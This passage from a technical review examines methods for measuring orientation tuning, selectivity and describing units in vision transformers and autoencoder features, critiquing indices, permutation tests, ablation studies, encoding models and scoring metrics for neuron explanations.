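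Squaring is a problem for units that can be negative, such as residual-stream channels. Suppose a channel sits at −10 for most orientations and rises to −8 for vertical stripes. The formula turns these values into 10 and 8, so vertical appears to produce the weakest response. Subtracting the response to a plain grey image before squaring would fix this. Autoencoder features in IRIS are never negative, so they don't have this problem.

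The order of steps 3 and 4 also matters. A unit that sums light and dark linearly will respond positively at some patches and negatively at others, depending on which part of a stripe each patch contains. Averaged over several stripes, these responses nearly cancel, and squaring the average doesn't recover them. Squaring the response at each token before averaging would prevent the cancellation.

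The gratings are also coarse. For a model with 16-pixel patches, the published formula gives a maximum frequency of 6 cycles per image. One cycle then covers about 37 pixels of a 224-pixel image, so a single patch contains less than half a cycle. Mohan and colleagues chose this limit to avoid sampling artefacts between patches, but it excludes gratings fine enough for a unit tuned to fine lines within a patch.

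### The selectivity index

The orientation selectivity index summarises how strongly a curve favours one orientation. First subtract the curve's minimum, $\tilde r(\theta_k) = \bar r(\theta_k) - \min_j \bar r(\theta_j)$. Then compute

$$\mathrm{OSI} = \frac{\left|\sum_k \tilde r(\theta_k)\,e^{2i\theta_k}\right|}{\sum_k \tilde r(\theta_k)}$$

Each response becomes an arrow whose length is the size of the response and whose direction is twice the orientation of the stripes. The angle is doubled because stripes look the same after a 180° turn. If the arrows mostly point the same way, their sum is long and the index is close to 1.

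If a unit's responses are 3, 1, 0 and 1 at orientations of 0°, 45°, 90° and 135°, doubling the angles gives arrows of those lengths pointing at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. The second and fourth arrows cancel, leaving a sum of length 3. The responses total 5, so the index is 3/5 = 0.6.

| Responses at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135° | Index |
|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 3, 1, 0, 1 | 0.6 |
| 100.3, 100.1, 100, 100.1 | 0.6 |
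| 2, 0, 2, 0 | 0 |

The third row shows the main weakness, which is that subtracting the minimum discards the size of the effect. The responses in that row vary by 0.3%, but after the subtraction they become 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0.1, which has the same shape as the second row. Without the subtraction, the index would be 0.0007. Units with negative responses do need some adjustment, but this one can make a nearly flat curve look selective. Step 5 can then choose that curve over a strong one, because it picks the most selective frequency regardless of how strongly the unit responds there.

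The unit in the last row responds equally to horizontal and vertical stripes and ignores oblique ones. It scores zero even though its response depends heavily on orientation. Such units are plausible in a network that cuts its input into square patches.

### The permutation test

Mohan and colleagues count a unit as selective if its index is higher than chance would produce. They shuffle the orientation labels on each of the unit's five frequency curves, recompute the index for each, and keep the largest. Taking the largest matters because the real index had the same five chances to be high. After $B$ shuffles, the p-value is

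$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{shuffled index} \ge \text{observed index}\}}{B+1}$$

The orientation recruitment score is the fraction of units with $p < 0.05$.

The shuffle test makes sense for a neuron because its responses vary from trial to trial. Even a cell that ignores orientation produces a jagged curve, and shuffling shows how high an index noise alone can produce. A frozen network has no such noise, so any smooth change in its response with orientation is real, however small, and shuffling will almost always destroy that smoothness.

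A unit whose response is $100 + 0.001\cos 2\theta$ at all five frequencies has an index of 0.5 after the minimum is subtracted. Shuffled versions of the 36 values typically score about 0.1, and the highest of five such scores exceeds 0.26 only about 5% of the time. The unit therefore passes easily, and would pass just as easily if the amplitude were 50 instead of 0.001. A low p-value here means that the curve is orderly, but it doesn't measure how strongly orientation affects the unit's response.

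The test also doesn't correct for the number of units. If all 2,048 features had curves with no order, about 102 would pass by chance. Mohan and colleagues mark blocks where fewer than 20 passed, so many features in those blocks were probably inactive during the gratings or had curves with more than one peak.

### Tuning bandwidth

Two units can prefer the same orientation and differ in how fast their responses fall off on either side. To measure this, Mohan and colleagues fit a bell-shaped curve that wraps around at 180°:

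$$r(\theta) = b + A\exp\big(\kappa[\cos 2(\theta-\theta_{\text{pref}}) - 1]\big)$$

The concentration $\kappa$ is larger for narrower curves. The response above the floor $b$ drops to half its peak when the exponential equals 1/2, which gives the half-width

$$\mathrm{HWHM} = \tfrac{1}{2}\arccos\!\left(1 - \frac{\ln 2}{\kappa}\right)$$

For $\kappa = 2$, the bracket is 0.653, whose arccosine is about 49°, so the half-width is about 25°. The same curve has a selectivity index of 0.74.

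For broad curves, with $\kappa$ below $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, Mohan and colleagues set the half-width to 90° because, they say, no half-height crossing exists there. But the formula has a real solution down to half that value and gives 45° at $\kappa = \ln 2$, so the assigned half-width jumps from 45° to 90° as $\kappa$ falls below the cutoff. They describe such units as rare, so the effect on their averages is probably small. Like the index, the half-width doesn't depend on $A$, so even a shallow curve can look sharply tuned.

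### The population similarity score

A network can also represent orientation in the pattern across its channels, without any single channel being well tuned. The representational similarity score tests for this. For each grating, average the residual-stream vectors over the patch tokens to get one vector $\mathbf{a}_i$. For every pair of gratings, compute two distances:

$$D^{\text{act}}_{ij} = 1 - \frac{\mathbf{a}_i\cdot\mathbf{a}_j}{\lVert\mathbf{a}_i\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{a}_j\rVert}, \qquad D^{\text{orient}}_{ij} = \frac{\text{angle between the stripes}}{90^\circ}$$

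The score is the Pearson correlation between the two over all 258,840 pairs. It is high when gratings of similar orientation produce similar vectors. Rotating the residual stream doesn't change the score, so it doesn't depend on the choice of axes. But because it is a correlation, it too fails to measure how large the differences between vectors are.

A network can still encode orientation when the score is low. Gratings also differ in frequency and phase, and the score falls if frequency affects the vectors more than orientation does. Mohan and colleagues fitted a linear model to predict $\sin 2\theta$ and $\cos 2\theta$ from the vectors, and it explained more than 95% of the variance in every layer of every model, including layers with low scores.

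Mohan and colleagues tested the linear model by dividing the gratings into five parts and predicting each part from the other four. This was an easy test, because most test gratings had the same orientation and spatial frequency as gratings in the training set, but a different phase. Leaving out all gratings of one spatial frequency would show whether the network represents orientation in a way that generalizes to stripes of a new width.

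### Controls for shallow and accidental tuning

The first control is an untrained network, because random weights can produce selective units. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* reports that about 250 of the 43,264 units in the fifth layer of a randomly initialised convolutional network respond more strongly to faces than to other images, at a threshold of $p < 0.001$. The risk of mistaking such selectivity for learned tuning is greater for orientation, since a network that responds smoothly to its input will produce smooth tuning curves with any weights.

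A threshold on modulation depth removes units whose responses barely change with orientation. One way to measure modulation depth is to divide the range of the tuning curve by the standard deviation of the unit's responses to photographs. The unit in the third row of the table has a range of 0.3. If its standard deviation on photographs is 20, the ratio is 0.3/20 = 0.015, which is far too small to call the unit an orientation detector. The ratio is also useful to report for units that pass the threshold.

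When a feature comes from an autoencoder trained on the activations, part of its measured selectivity may come from the autoencoder. In *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks*, a sparse-coding network, a linear autoencoder and an autoencoder with a sigmoid nonlinearity all learned oriented filters from a million patches of natural images, but the sparse-coding network was more selective for gratings than the other two. The untrained control should therefore have its own autoencoder, trained on its activations.

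Researchers can use natural images to test whether a unit's tuning to gratings holds for other stimuli. *Reconstructing visual illusory experiences from human brain activity* reports that network units' responses to a line's orientation depended on the background, especially in middle and higher layers. The experimenters therefore accepted a unit only if it preferred the same orientation on two versions of the background. Mohan and colleagues acknowledge that gratings don't capture how their models process orientation in natural scenes. Placing photographs behind the gratings, or rotating photographs to 36 different angles, would start to address this limitation.

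### How training, size and depth affect orientation tuning

Mohan and colleagues compared networks of about 300 million parameters trained in five ways. The population similarity score rose in the early layers of most networks and then fell. It stayed high until a relative depth of about 0.6 in the two DINO models, but had dropped sharply by a relative depth of 0.1 in AIMv2, which learns by predicting a sequence of patches and text. In MAE, which learns to fill in hidden patches, the score was still rising in the last layer. MAE also kept the most selective features in the deep layers, perhaps because filling in pixels requires information about edge orientation until the end.

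Bandwidths were mostly between 15° and 40°, within the range Mohan and colleagues take from V1 measurements. DINOv3 had a greater number of selective features than DINOv2, but they were more broadly tuned.

They concluded that the training method matters more than data or architecture. To test the effect of data, they compared OpenCLIP with MetaCLIP, which uses the same objective on different images, and with SigLIP 2, which changes the data, the objective and the patch size together. This is a reasonable control within one family, but it can't show that data and architecture are unimportant in the comparison between DINOv2, MAE and AIMv2, because each is represented by one model and they differ in more than their objective.

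The similarity score barely changed with model size. Within four families, from about 22 million to over a billion parameters, the curves nearly overlapped when plotted against relative depth. The exception was AIMv2, whose versions all have 24 blocks and differ only in width. Width does not explain the exception, because the small and base versions of DINOv2 also differ in width but not depth (both have 12 blocks), as do those of DeiT III, a supervised model, and their curves still overlap. This contradicts Mohan and colleagues' suggestion that added depth preserves the orientation code while added width changes it.

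The study tracked tuning over training by testing MLP neurons in successive checkpoints of OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 and in an untrained copy. The earliest layers reached their final selectivity very early in training. Early and middle layers ended with more selective neurons than the untrained network, while deep layers gradually lost selectivity. The untrained comparison makes this the best-controlled result in the paper, although it covers a single model. The comparison also shows that random weights produce a fair number of "selective" neurons, as expected from the permutation test.

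### Predicting where to start fine-tuning

Mohan and colleagues also tried to put the similarity score to practical use. When people adapt a trained network to a new task, they often freeze the early blocks and train only the later ones. They usually choose the first block to train by trying several.

The experiments used six networks: DINOv3 in three sizes, MAE, AIMv2 and DeiT III. Each network was adapted from nine starting depths on nine tasks, including depth estimation, segmentation and edge detection, with five random seeds. The best starting depth, averaged over tasks, was at or very close to the peak of the similarity score. For DINOv3 both were at a relative depth of 0.25, and for AIMv2 at about 0.1. Across starting depths, the score's correlation with performance was 0.83, the highest of the nine measures compared.

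The result would save a lot of computing if it held up, since the sweep for the largest DINOv3 model took three and a half days on one high-end processor. However, three of the six networks belong to one family and peak at the same depth, and Mohan and colleagues ran no formal significance test. MAE's similarity score was also still rising at the last layer in the earlier comparison, so if its two peaks coincide, training only the last block should work best. That conflicts with the reported sharp drop in performance when training starts in the last few blocks.

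Even a reliable match would not show that orientation tuning causes good fine-tuning. Orientation tuning could just mark the depth at which a network shifts from representing general image structure to representing the features of its original task.

### Latent units in models of mouse V1

The same tests can also be applied to models trained to predict recorded neurons. In *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026) trained eight models on V1 recordings from three freely moving mice. The models are convolutional networks followed by a recurrent layer, so the results may not carry over to transformers such as V1T. In each model, Lima and colleagues tested the 108 outputs of the convolutional part. These are latent (internal) units, and none corresponds to a single recorded neuron.

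Lima and colleagues used 16 orientations, 16 phases and eight spatial frequencies, then averaged each unit's responses over phase and frequency. The selectivity index was $0.297 \pm 0.085$, and the preferred spatial frequency was about 0.08 cycles per degree. They describe both values as broadly compatible with mouse V1, but warn that this doesn't make the units equivalent to neurons.

Lima and colleagues' index uses the same formula as IRIS, but the values aren't comparable. IRIS keeps each unit's most selective frequency, which pushes the index up. Averaging over frequencies usually pulls it down, and plain averaging over phases has a stronger effect on linear units. A response of $A\cos(\phi - \phi_0)$ averages to zero over evenly spaced phases, so even a perfectly orientation-selective linear unit would have a flat tuning curve. Lima and colleagues excluded units whose responses varied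 by less than $10^{-6}$, which removes rounding error but would let through almost any shallow curve.

Predictive accuracy doesn't determine the tuning inside a model. Two models predicted the neurons almost equally well, with correlations of 0.527 and 0.533, but a linear classifier reading their latent units picked the correct orientation out of eight 77.6% of the time in the first and 61.4% in the second. Across models, the classifier's accuracy was only weakly related to the selectivity of single units ($r = 0.31$, $p = 0.053$), so a population can carry plenty of information about orientation even when its individual units are weakly selective.

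### Most exciting images

Gratings can only reveal tuning to properties that the experimenter varied. An alternative is to use the network's gradients to search for the image that most activates the unit. Neuroscientists call the result a most exciting image, and machine-learning researchers call the method activation maximisation.

Ghiasi and colleagues made their pictures of MLP neurons this way. Simply raising a unit's response step by step from random noise tends to produce high-frequency patterns that drive the unit and look like nothing. They therefore maximised

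$$\sum_k \Big[r\big(a_k(\mathbf{x})\big) - \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}\big(a_k(\mathbf{x})\big)\Big]$$

where $r$ is the unit's response summed over patches. TV, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so $\lambda$ sets the penalty for roughness. Each $a_k$ is a random change to the image, made by shifting it slightly, altering its colours and adding noise. An image that scores well under all these changes can't rely on a precise arrangement of pixels.

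When the image's contrast is limited, the image that most strongly activates a linear unit with weights $\mathbf{w}$ is proportional to $\mathbf{w}$, the same pattern that noise averaging estimates. For a unit that sums the squares of two filters, many images can be equally good, and the one the search finds depends on the starting noise. Running the search from several starting points shows whether there is one best image or many.

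The method can find selectivity that no grating would reveal. In networks trained with CLIP, Ghiasi and colleagues found neurons that each responded to a wide range of pictures sharing an abstract theme, such as morbidity. They also showed the photographs that activated each neuron most. This is a sensible check because a synthetic image may activate a neuron through a quirk that never occurs in photographs. They note that earlier work on convolutional networks suggests such photographs may be more informative than generated images.

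A most exciting image shows only the peak of a unit's tuning. Two units with tuning half-widths of 15° and 40° could have the same most exciting image, so the experimenter still has to vary the image and measure how fast the response falls. For an output of V1T, the image is a prediction of what will excite the recorded neuron, and only an experiment on the animal can confirm it.

### Does the network use its selective units?

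A unit can be sharply tuned and still contribute nothing to the network's answer. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) make the same point about highly selective units that linear classifiers pick out as important, and note that removing these units can test whether the network relies on them. Removal, or ablation, usually means setting a unit to zero for every image and measuring how much performance drops.

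Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested units selective for a class of object. They compared a unit's mean response to its favourite class, $\mu_{\max}$, with its mean response to all other classes, $\mu_{-\max}$:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

In small networks that classify handwritten digits, selectivity hardly predicted the damage from removing a unit (rank correlation 0.095). In convolutional networks trained on small colour photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage.

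Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy is the wrong measure of a unit's importance. They removed a unit that responds to beds from a convolutional network trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. A 23-point loss in one class out of 365 changes the average by only 0.06 points. Removing a more selective unit caused a larger loss in its worst-affected class but a smaller loss in overall accuracy.

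Picking the worst-affected class after the fact exaggerates the loss somewhat, because the largest of 365 changes will be partly due to luck. Choosing the class on half of the images and measuring the loss on the other half would correct for this. But luck can't explain why the affected classes match the images that activate the unit most. For example, removing a waterfall unit lowered the score on waterfalls by 50 points and also lowered the scores on fountains and hot springs.

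Single-unit ablation can also miss a function that several units share. If five units all detect beds, removing one may change nothing. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes later experiments that removed many units together and found selectivity mildly beneficial. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, silencing groups of face-selective units caused recognition losses that correlated with the units' activations ($r = -0.61$).

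In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos tested whether networks need class-selective units by adding a term to the training objective that discourages or encourages class selectivity. Networks could do without most of their class selectivity, and some performed better with less. This doesn't contradict Zhou and colleagues, since a network may rely on its bed unit even if it could have learned the task another way. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that removing class-selective neurons does more harm early in training than later.

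There is less evidence on orientation selectivity than on class selectivity. Morcos and colleagues didn't test selectivity for features simpler than classes. According to *Selectivity considered harmful*, Ukita found in 2018 that removing strongly orientation-selective units from convolutional networks reduced accuracy more than removing weakly selective ones. The same may not be true of transformers, since OpenCLIP depends on register neurons even though their tuning looks uninteresting.

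A fair test in a vision transformer would remove a group of orientation-selective MLP neurons from one layer and compare the damage with that from removing the same number of unselective neurons. The two groups should have similar average activations and weight sizes, since Zhou and colleagues found that the size of a unit's weights by itself predicted the damage. The experimenter should set neurons to their mean as well as to zero, because Morcos and colleagues found that the two methods caused different amounts of damage. The tasks should include some that depend on orientation, such as edge detection, since a network could lose much of its orientation tuning and still tell very different objects apart.

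## Testing a description of a transformer unit on held-out images

A receptive field describes where in the image a unit responds, and a tuning curve shows which pattern it prefers. Together they predict that the unit will respond strongly to any photograph with that pattern in that place. Testing this prediction requires a formula for calculating the predicted response from an image, and a set of images not used to produce the description.

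### Combining location and tuning in one formula

St-Yves and Naselaris (2017), in *The feature-weighted receptive field*, built a formula of this kind to predict fMRI responses to photographs. It starts from feature maps, each of which gives the strength of one feature at every position in the image. One map might hold vertical edges and another the amount of red. The predicted response to image $\mathbf{x}$ is

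$$\hat r(\mathbf{x}) = b + \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \sum_{i,j} g_{ij}\,\phi^k_{ij}(\mathbf{x})$$

where $\phi^k_{ij}$ is the value of map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, and $b$ is a constant. The spatial weights $g_{ij}$ follow a two-dimensional Gaussian, and $w_k$ is the weight of feature $k$. St-Yves and Naselaris call these the "where" and "what" parts of the model.

The model is separable, meaning that every feature has the same spatial weights, so it needs far fewer parameters. With 24 maps of stripe strength, for eight orientations and three stripe widths, on a 14 × 14 grid, a separate weight for each feature at each position would require 4,704 weights. The separable model needs 24 feature weights, three numbers for the Gaussian and the constant.

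An experimenter who has mapped a unit can use the measured receptive field as $g$ and the tuning curve as $w$, then fit only an overall scale and the constant. This tests the measured description, whereas fitting all the parameters to photographs tests whether any description of this form would work. If the fitted model does well and the measured one does badly, the problem is in the measurements, perhaps because the unit responds differently to gratings or noise than to photographs.

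The experimenter has to understand the maps. The tokens that enter the unit's own block would predict its response extremely well, because the network computes the response from them, but they would not explain it.

Some units don't fit a separable model. Suppose a unit adds the amount of red in the top left to the strength of vertical edges in the bottom right, and the two vary independently with equal variance. The best separable model can explain only half of the unit's variance, a correlation of 0.71, because if it gives weight to red in the top left and edges in the bottom right, it must also give weight to edges in the top left and red in the bottom right.

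Attention causes a further difficulty because the region a unit draws on can change from image to image. In *Transformer brain encoders explain human high-level visual responses*, Adeli, Minni and Kriegeskorte (2025) compared fixed regions with regions selected by attention for predicting fMRI responses from DINOv2's patch tokens. For their first participant, a separable model explained 49% of the variance that a model of the image could explain. Ridge regression with a weight for every feature at every position explained 56%, and a model that used attention to select a region for each image explained 60%. The attention model's improvement over ridge regression was mostly in high-level visual areas. Units in a transformer's later blocks receive their input through attention, so using a fixed region could also make predictions of their responses less accurate.

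### Fitting the model and splitting the images

Once the Gaussian is fixed, each map reduces to one number per image, $z_k = \sum_{ij} g_{ij}\phi^k_{ij}$. With these numbers in a matrix $Z$, one row per image, and the unit's centred responses in a vector $\mathbf{r}$, ridge regression finds the weights that minimise

$$\lVert \mathbf{r} - Z\mathbf{w}\rVert^2 + \alpha\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert^2$$

The second term penalises large weights and so reduces overfitting. The solution is $\mathbf{w} = (Z^\top Z + \alpha I)^{-1}Z^\top\mathbf{r}$. The full procedure is:

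1. Choose a unit at one token and record its response to tens of thousands of photographs, preferably ones the network didn't train on.
2. Divide the photographs into training, validation and test sets, for example 70%, 10% and 20%.
3. For each candidate centre and width of the Gaussian, compute $Z$ and rescale its columns using the means and standard deviations of the training images. Fit $\mathbf{w}$ with each of several penalties $\alpha$.
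4. Keep the combination of centre, width and $\alpha$ that best predicts the validation responses.
5. Predict the test responses, once.
6. Without refitting anything, predict the responses to images of another kind, such as drawings.

St-Yves and Naselaris used gradient descent with early stopping instead of ridge regression. *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images* describes the ridge version, in which the fMRI model uses a grid search over centre, radius and penalty, scored on 3,000 held-out pairs of images and responses. When recordings are scarce, researchers often reuse the data through cross-validation. For example, *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) tests on each fifth of its fMRI data in turn and chooses the penalty within the other four fifths. For a transformer unit, it is simpler to run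 more images.

The data must be split into training and test sets by image, not by token. Suppose an experimenter records one MLP neuron at all 196 patch tokens of each image and puts a random 80% of the tokens in the training set. Each test token then shares its image with about 156 training tokens. Attention has mixed information among these tokens, so their activations are related, and a flexible model can score well by recognising the image.

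Near-duplicates cause the same problem in a split by image. Frames from one video or two crops of one photograph should stay on the same side of the split. An experimenter can find near-duplicates by comparing all the images using a second network's features and inspecting the closest pairs, then treat each cluster as one image when splitting. The photographs that first suggested the description belong in the training set. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) set the same rule for explanations in words in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*.

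The validation score is too high to report because it is the highest of many scores. With 500 validation images, the correlation for a model with no predictive power has a standard deviation of about 0.045 around zero. The best of 1,000 independent models of that kind would reach about 0.14. Neighbouring Gaussians give similar predictions, so the real inflation is smaller, but scoring the chosen model on the test set avoids it altogether. If the experimenter studies the test errors and revises the description, the next version needs new test images.

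A wrong description can still pass a test on new photographs. Suppose a unit responds to vertical edges, but the experimenter describes it as a building detector. If vertical edges and buildings have a correlation of 0.9 across photographs, the description will also score 0.9, however carefully the experimenter separates the held-out photographs from the rest. The procedure therefore ends with a test on images in which such features vary independently, where this description will score zero.

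Including both features in the model doesn't fully solve this, because ridge regression splits weight between correlated features. With standardised features and a penalty equal to a tenth of the number of images, a unit that depends only on edges gets weights of 0.725 for edges and 0.225 for buildings. The predictions still correlate at 0.99 with the unit's responses to photographs, so a high score doesn't show that the weights are correct.

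Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, found a related problem when comparing whole models. They replaced brain recordings with artificial networks of known design, then tested whether standard methods, including linear encoding models, identified the right design. The methods' success varied considerably and depended partly on the images used.

### A unit without noise

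Because a transformer unit has no trial-to-trial noise, a perfect description would reach a correlation of 1, which even a perfect model of a recorded neuron could not. All the error on the test images comes from the description, including its fitted weights. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) argues for testing neuroscience's methods on artificial networks, partly because researchers can observe and manipulate these networks perfectly.

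The same score therefore means different things for a neuron and a transformer unit. A correlation of 0.7 accounts for 49% of the variance. For a noisy neuron, that may be nearly everything a model could explain, but for a transformer unit, the description leaves about half of the variance unexplained.

The experimenter can check whether more data would help by refitting the model on half of the training images and comparing validation scores. If the score hardly changes, the weights are already well estimated and the problem is the choice of features or the separable form.

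Comparing the full model with two simpler ones shows how much the receptive field and the features each contribute to its predictions. One simpler model keeps the receptive field but replaces the features with overall contrast, and the other keeps the features but averages them over the whole image. If the second predicts as well as the full model, the receptive field adds nothing to the prediction, regardless of how its map looks.

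### Scoring a unit that is rarely active

Sparse-autoencoder features are inactive on most images, and the usual scores can be badly misleading for such units. Suppose a unit is active on 100 of 10,000 test images, and its description predicts activity on those 100 and on 300 others. The unit might respond only to dalmatians, while the experimenter has described it as a dog detector.

| Score | How to compute it | Result |
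|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct predictions out of all images: 9,700 / 10,000 | 97% |
| Recall | Active images that the description covers: 100 / 100 | 100% |
| Precision | Predicted images on which the unit is active: 100 / 400 | 25% |
| Intersection over union (IoU) | Images in both groups out of images in either: 100 / 400 | 0.25 |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 0.40 |
| Correlation | $\frac{100 \times 9{,}600}{\sqrt{400 \times 100 \times 9{,}900 \times 9{,}600}}$ | 0.49 |

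Accuracy is useless here, because a description that never predicts activity would score 99%. Recall is perfect despite the 300 false alarms, because it doesn't count them. Testing only the top-activating images also misses the false alarms. All of those images show dogs, so the description looks flawless.

Adding some random images only partly solves the problem. A test might use 25 of the active images and 25 drawn at random from all 10,000. Only 3% of the 10,000 images are false alarms, so about 47% of such samples contain none, and in those the description gets a perfect correlation.

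Oikarinen and colleagues turned this concern into two sanity checks for scores. They took a correct description of a unit and made it too narrow by removing half of the images it covers, or too broad by adding random images until it covered twice as many. A useful score should drop in both cases. Of 18 scores, only correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and the area under the precision-recall curve passed both checks. Recall never dropped when the description became too broad. Accuracy and Spearman's rank correlation failed both checks, and correlation also failed when it was computed on a mix of top-activating and random images. Most failures came from units that are rarely active.

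They also tested the scores on units whose function they knew, such as those in a classifier's final layer. Correlation was best at ranking correct descriptions above incorrect ones, followed by cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is also sensitive to a unit's average activation, so correlation is the safer default.

Correlation ignores scale, so predictions that are all ten times too large can still have a perfect correlation with the responses. If a model is meant to predict the size of a response, the experimenter should also report $R^2$, which is one minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the responses.

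The test set also needs enough images that activate the unit. If 1% of images activate it, a random test set of 100 images has a 37% chance of containing none of them. Even a set of 1,000 would contain only about ten, so the score would depend heavily on which ten were drawn.

### Having people or a similarity model predict the unit

People who understand what a unit responds to should be able to predict its response to an image they haven't seen, even without a formula. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) reports a test in which each person saw nine strongly and nine weakly activating examples, then chose between two new images. The test covered 767 units in nine models, with about 30 people per unit. People scored 80% on ViT-B/32.

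Accuracy was around 80% for all nine models when the new images came from the two extremes of the unit's range. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with less extreme images for ResNet-50 and a version of it trained with CLIP. Accuracy dropped sharply even when the strong image came from the 99th percentile. Such an image still activates the unit more strongly than 99% of photographs do, so people had understood only the very top of the unit's range. Zimmermann and colleagues didn't run this harder test on the transformers, where accuracy may drop in a similar way.

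Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the people with DreamSim, a model of how similar two images look to humans. For each new image $q$, they computed its average similarity to the strongly activating examples minus its average similarity to the weakly activating ones, $\Delta(q)$. The estimated probability of choosing correctly is

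$$p = \sigma\big(a\,[\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-)]\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $q^+$ is the image that activates the unit more and $q^-$ the other one. The constant $a$ is set to match human scores. The published value is 0.16, but DreamSim's similarities lie between −1 and 1, so multiplying by 0.16 could never give a probability above about 0.65. Some units scored 0.99, so the code probably divides by 0.16.

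Averaged over 20 pairs of images, the automated score had a correlation of 0.80 with human scores for individual units. The highest correlation possible was about 0.82, because 30 people give only a rough estimate of a unit's score. In a stricter test, Zimmermann and colleagues used the automated score to pick the easiest and hardest units in two convolutional networks before anyone had rated them, and 236 new participants found the units easy or hard as predicted.

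They could then score more than 70 million units in 835 models. Models that classify images more accurately tended to have less interpretable units. But the score measures whether the images at the top of a unit's range look alike and differ from those at the bottom. It doesn't test any stated description, and it gives little information about the middle of the range. Its images also came from the ImageNet training set, which was part of every model's training data.

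Colin and colleagues used a clicking test, in which people have no second image to rule out, and also asked people to describe features in their own words. People described features of the ordinary supervised ViT-B better than those of DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP or SigLIP, as measured by how well a description matched the feature's images and how well people agreed with each other. People were most confident about DINOv2's features, although they agreed least about them and were least accurate at locating them.

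The clicking test uses a new image, but one in which the feature matters to the network's prediction. The score for descriptions uses crops from the feature's nine most activating images, which the participants had already seen. Neither test would penalise someone who called the dalmatian unit a dog detector and clicked on the dog.

### Predicting activations from words

The test can catch that mistake only if it includes images that match the description but leave the unit inactive. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, did this by having people judge whether images contained the described concept, then correlating their answers with the unit's activation over the whole dataset. Labelling every image would have cost about $600 per description. They cut the number of images about thirtyfold by mostly showing people images that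 strongly affect the correlation, and corrected for the uneven sampling by giving over-represented images less weight.

Human error is a serious problem for rare concepts. Raters were wrong an estimated 13% of the time. If a concept is present in 100 of 10,000 images, one rater will correctly mark about 87 of them and wrongly mark about 1,287 others. Even a perfect description would then have a correlation of only 0.21, because the labels are noisy even though the unit is not.

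Combining several raters' answers with Bayes' rule reduced the number of ratings needed by a further factor of about five. If the starting probability that a concept is present is 1% and three raters all report it, the probability rises to only 75%, whereas a majority vote would treat the concept as certainly present.

In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024), a model does the labelling. Oikarinen and Weng first showed that a neuron's strongest activations aren't enough to describe it. They removed each neuron of ResNet-50 in turn and measured the effect on the network's output for 50,000 images. The 100 images that activated a neuron most accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect. One neuron activated strongly for snow and skiing and more weakly for dogs.

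They therefore describe each neuron as a weighted sum of concepts:

$$\hat r(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{k} w_k\,P(c_k \mid \mathbf{x})$$

Here $P(c_k \mid \mathbf{x})$ is the probability that concept $c_k$ is present in the image, estimated by SigLIP, a network that matches images with text. A sparse regression picks promising concepts, and a step-by-step search keeps at most ten. The weights were fitted on 70% of the images, with 10% used for validation and 20% for testing. A different SigLIP model supplied the probabilities for the test. Using the same model for both fitting and testing could reward an explanation based on that model's mistakes.

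| Model | Average held-out correlation, linear explanation | Average held-out correlation, CLIP-Dissect (one concept) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.377 | 0.187 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.349 | 0.172 |
| ViT-L/32 | 0.218 | 0.055 |

For the two transformers, the scores cover the MLP neurons in the last block. A correlation of 0.349 corresponds to about 12% of the variance and 0.218 to about 5%, so even the better explanations leave most of the variance unexplained. Some of the unexplained variance may come from SigLIP's errors in detecting which concepts are present.

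Oikarinen and Weng also replaced each ResNet-50 neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measured how closely the network's output was preserved. On a scale where 0 is no better than using the neuron's average activation and 1 is perfect, the linear explanations scored 0.073. The test is demanding, but the result shows that a description can beat its rivals and still be a poor substitute for the neuron.

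*Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) predicts activations token by token in models that process both images and text. In the examples it shows, the predictions match the real activations. Such examples can reveal what a description gets right, but measuring how often the predictions are accurate requires scores over a random set of neurons and images.

### Encoding models of transformer units are rare

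Few published studies seem to fit an encoding model directly to units in a vision transformer. The linear explanations come closest, but they have no term for location. Oikarinen and Weng acknowledge that this makes them less suitable for earlier layers, and add that the concept scores don't have to describe whole images. Their formula would become the separable model if it had a score for each concept at each patch and spatial weights to combine those scores.

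Maps of edges and colours are a more natural choice than concepts for units in early blocks. An autoencoder feature also needs a threshold after the weighted sum, because the feature is exactly zero on most images and a linear prediction almost never is. The threshold can be fitted on the training images along with the weights.

The choice of units also affects the result. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) treats every channel at every token of a vision transformer as a "neuron", then selects 2,000 of up to 151,296 using a method based on their maximum activations. That may suit a comparison of whole populations, but an experimenter reporting how well descriptions work for a layer should draw units at random and include the failures, because strongly active units may be easier to describe than the rest.

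## Predicting recorded neurons from transformer features

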